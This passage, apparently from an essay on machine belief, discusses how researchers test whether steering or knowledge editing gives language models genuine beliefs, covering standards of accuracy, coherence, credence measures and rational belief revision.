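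The models did not seem to reach these judgements by working out what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in various situations, and separately which situations could have led her to say the paradoxical sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent, and reasoning made the inconsistency worse. With reasoning on, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of cases, so they may have been applying a rule learned from their training text.

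One could ask a steered model whether Darrieux's mother tongue was English and then whether it believes so. If it answers "yes" and then "no", steering may have changed only what the model asserts. But answering "yes" to both is weak evidence of belief, because the model would do the same if steering had simply made it more likely to say "yes", or if it had learned not to say "p, but I don't believe it".

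### Standards for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. To be accurate, it must be mostly right about settled matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence includes giving the same verdict when a claim is reworded and extending to combinations of claims, such as those joined by "and".

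Deliberately choosing a false p need not violate the accuracy requirement, which applies to the representation as a whole. But steering that made the model wrong about most other facts would violate it, which is another reason to ask control questions with the vector switched on.

Negation, paraphrase and entailment tests mainly address coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider too weak on its own. Their examples of things that could pass for truth include what most Westerners believe and what is true in some other possible world. A model would need to represent something close to the second in order to suppose something. To test whether a model uses a belief, they suggest weakening the belief and checking whether the model's decisions get worse. For instance, a model might be asked what to take out in the rain. If it chooses a newspaper over an umbrella after the experimenter pushes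 its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it was probably relying on that belief.

Hase and colleagues (2024) judge edited models by the standard of rational belief revision. They compare the edited model with an ideal Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs, learns the new fact, and adjusts each belief by the right amount. This standard is more demanding than logical consistency because many of the adjustments are matters of degree. For example, learning that an athlete plays as a striker should make football more likely than basketball, but not certain.

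The right adjustment also depends on what the agent already believed, so two rational agents can learn the same fact and draw different conclusions. An answer that looks like a fail could be reasonable given the model's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues doubt that current editing methods could produce rational revision, since these methods just make a chosen output more likely. Ordinary training doesn't clearly teach a model to revise its other beliefs to match a new one.

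Both standards need some measure of how strongly a model believes a claim. *Are language models rational?* proposes asking whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)].

When "yes" and "no" are the only answers, this is the probability used in the common and opposed shifts. By this definition, a vector that pushes every answer toward "yes" raises the model's credence in every proposition, including both p and not-p. The paper says the formula captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that lies. For a steered model, the formula is a reasonable measure of belief only if other tests have shown that an answer bias is unlikely.

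### How much coherence does belief require?

In 2021, Hase and colleagues argued for a lenient standard for belief, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was willing to credit even thermostats with beliefs. They treated logical consistency as one of several properties that a believer has to some degree, along with sensitivity to new information. Too strict a standard, they argued, would exclude much of what people sincerely say they believe. On this view, the models they tested could have beliefs to a limited extent even though the models rarely followed the contrapositive.

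Stricter views require the beliefs to form a system. In the classical theory of belief revision, an ideal agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson required less, but he held that a supposed belief that doesn't cohere with others isn't a belief.

No human being would meet a standard of belief that required drawing every consequence of a claim. Hase and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that trying to find them all would not be sensible for an agent with other things to do. A defender of this standard can reply that people's mistakes occur against a mostly coherent background, and that we use this background to tell which claim they believe. If someone says that Darrieux's mother tongue was English but also agrees that it was French and that she knew no English as a child, we have little reason to think they believe the first claim rather than having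 memorised a sentence.

The best reply for the tolerant view is that this background also comes in degrees, and no particular amount of it turns a memorised sentence into a belief. It may be more useful to say where a model relies on a claim and where it doesn't. For example, one model calculated with an inverse cube law of gravity and then called the law false. Saying so describes the model better than a verdict on whether it believed the law.

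The choice of view matters most for remote consequences. Missing a consequence several steps away can count as an ordinary lapse on a tolerant view, but not on one that requires complete inference. On both views, it is strong evidence against belief if a model accepts both p and not-p for Darrieux while handling the same kind of negation correctly for Davis.

The views can also disagree about a model that passes. Suppose its answers about Darrieux after an edit are as coherent as its answers about Davis, but neither set is very coherent. On the tolerant view, the edit has produced a belief about as good as the model's other beliefs. Someone with a stricter view could agree that the two sets are equally coherent and conclude that the model believes neither claim.
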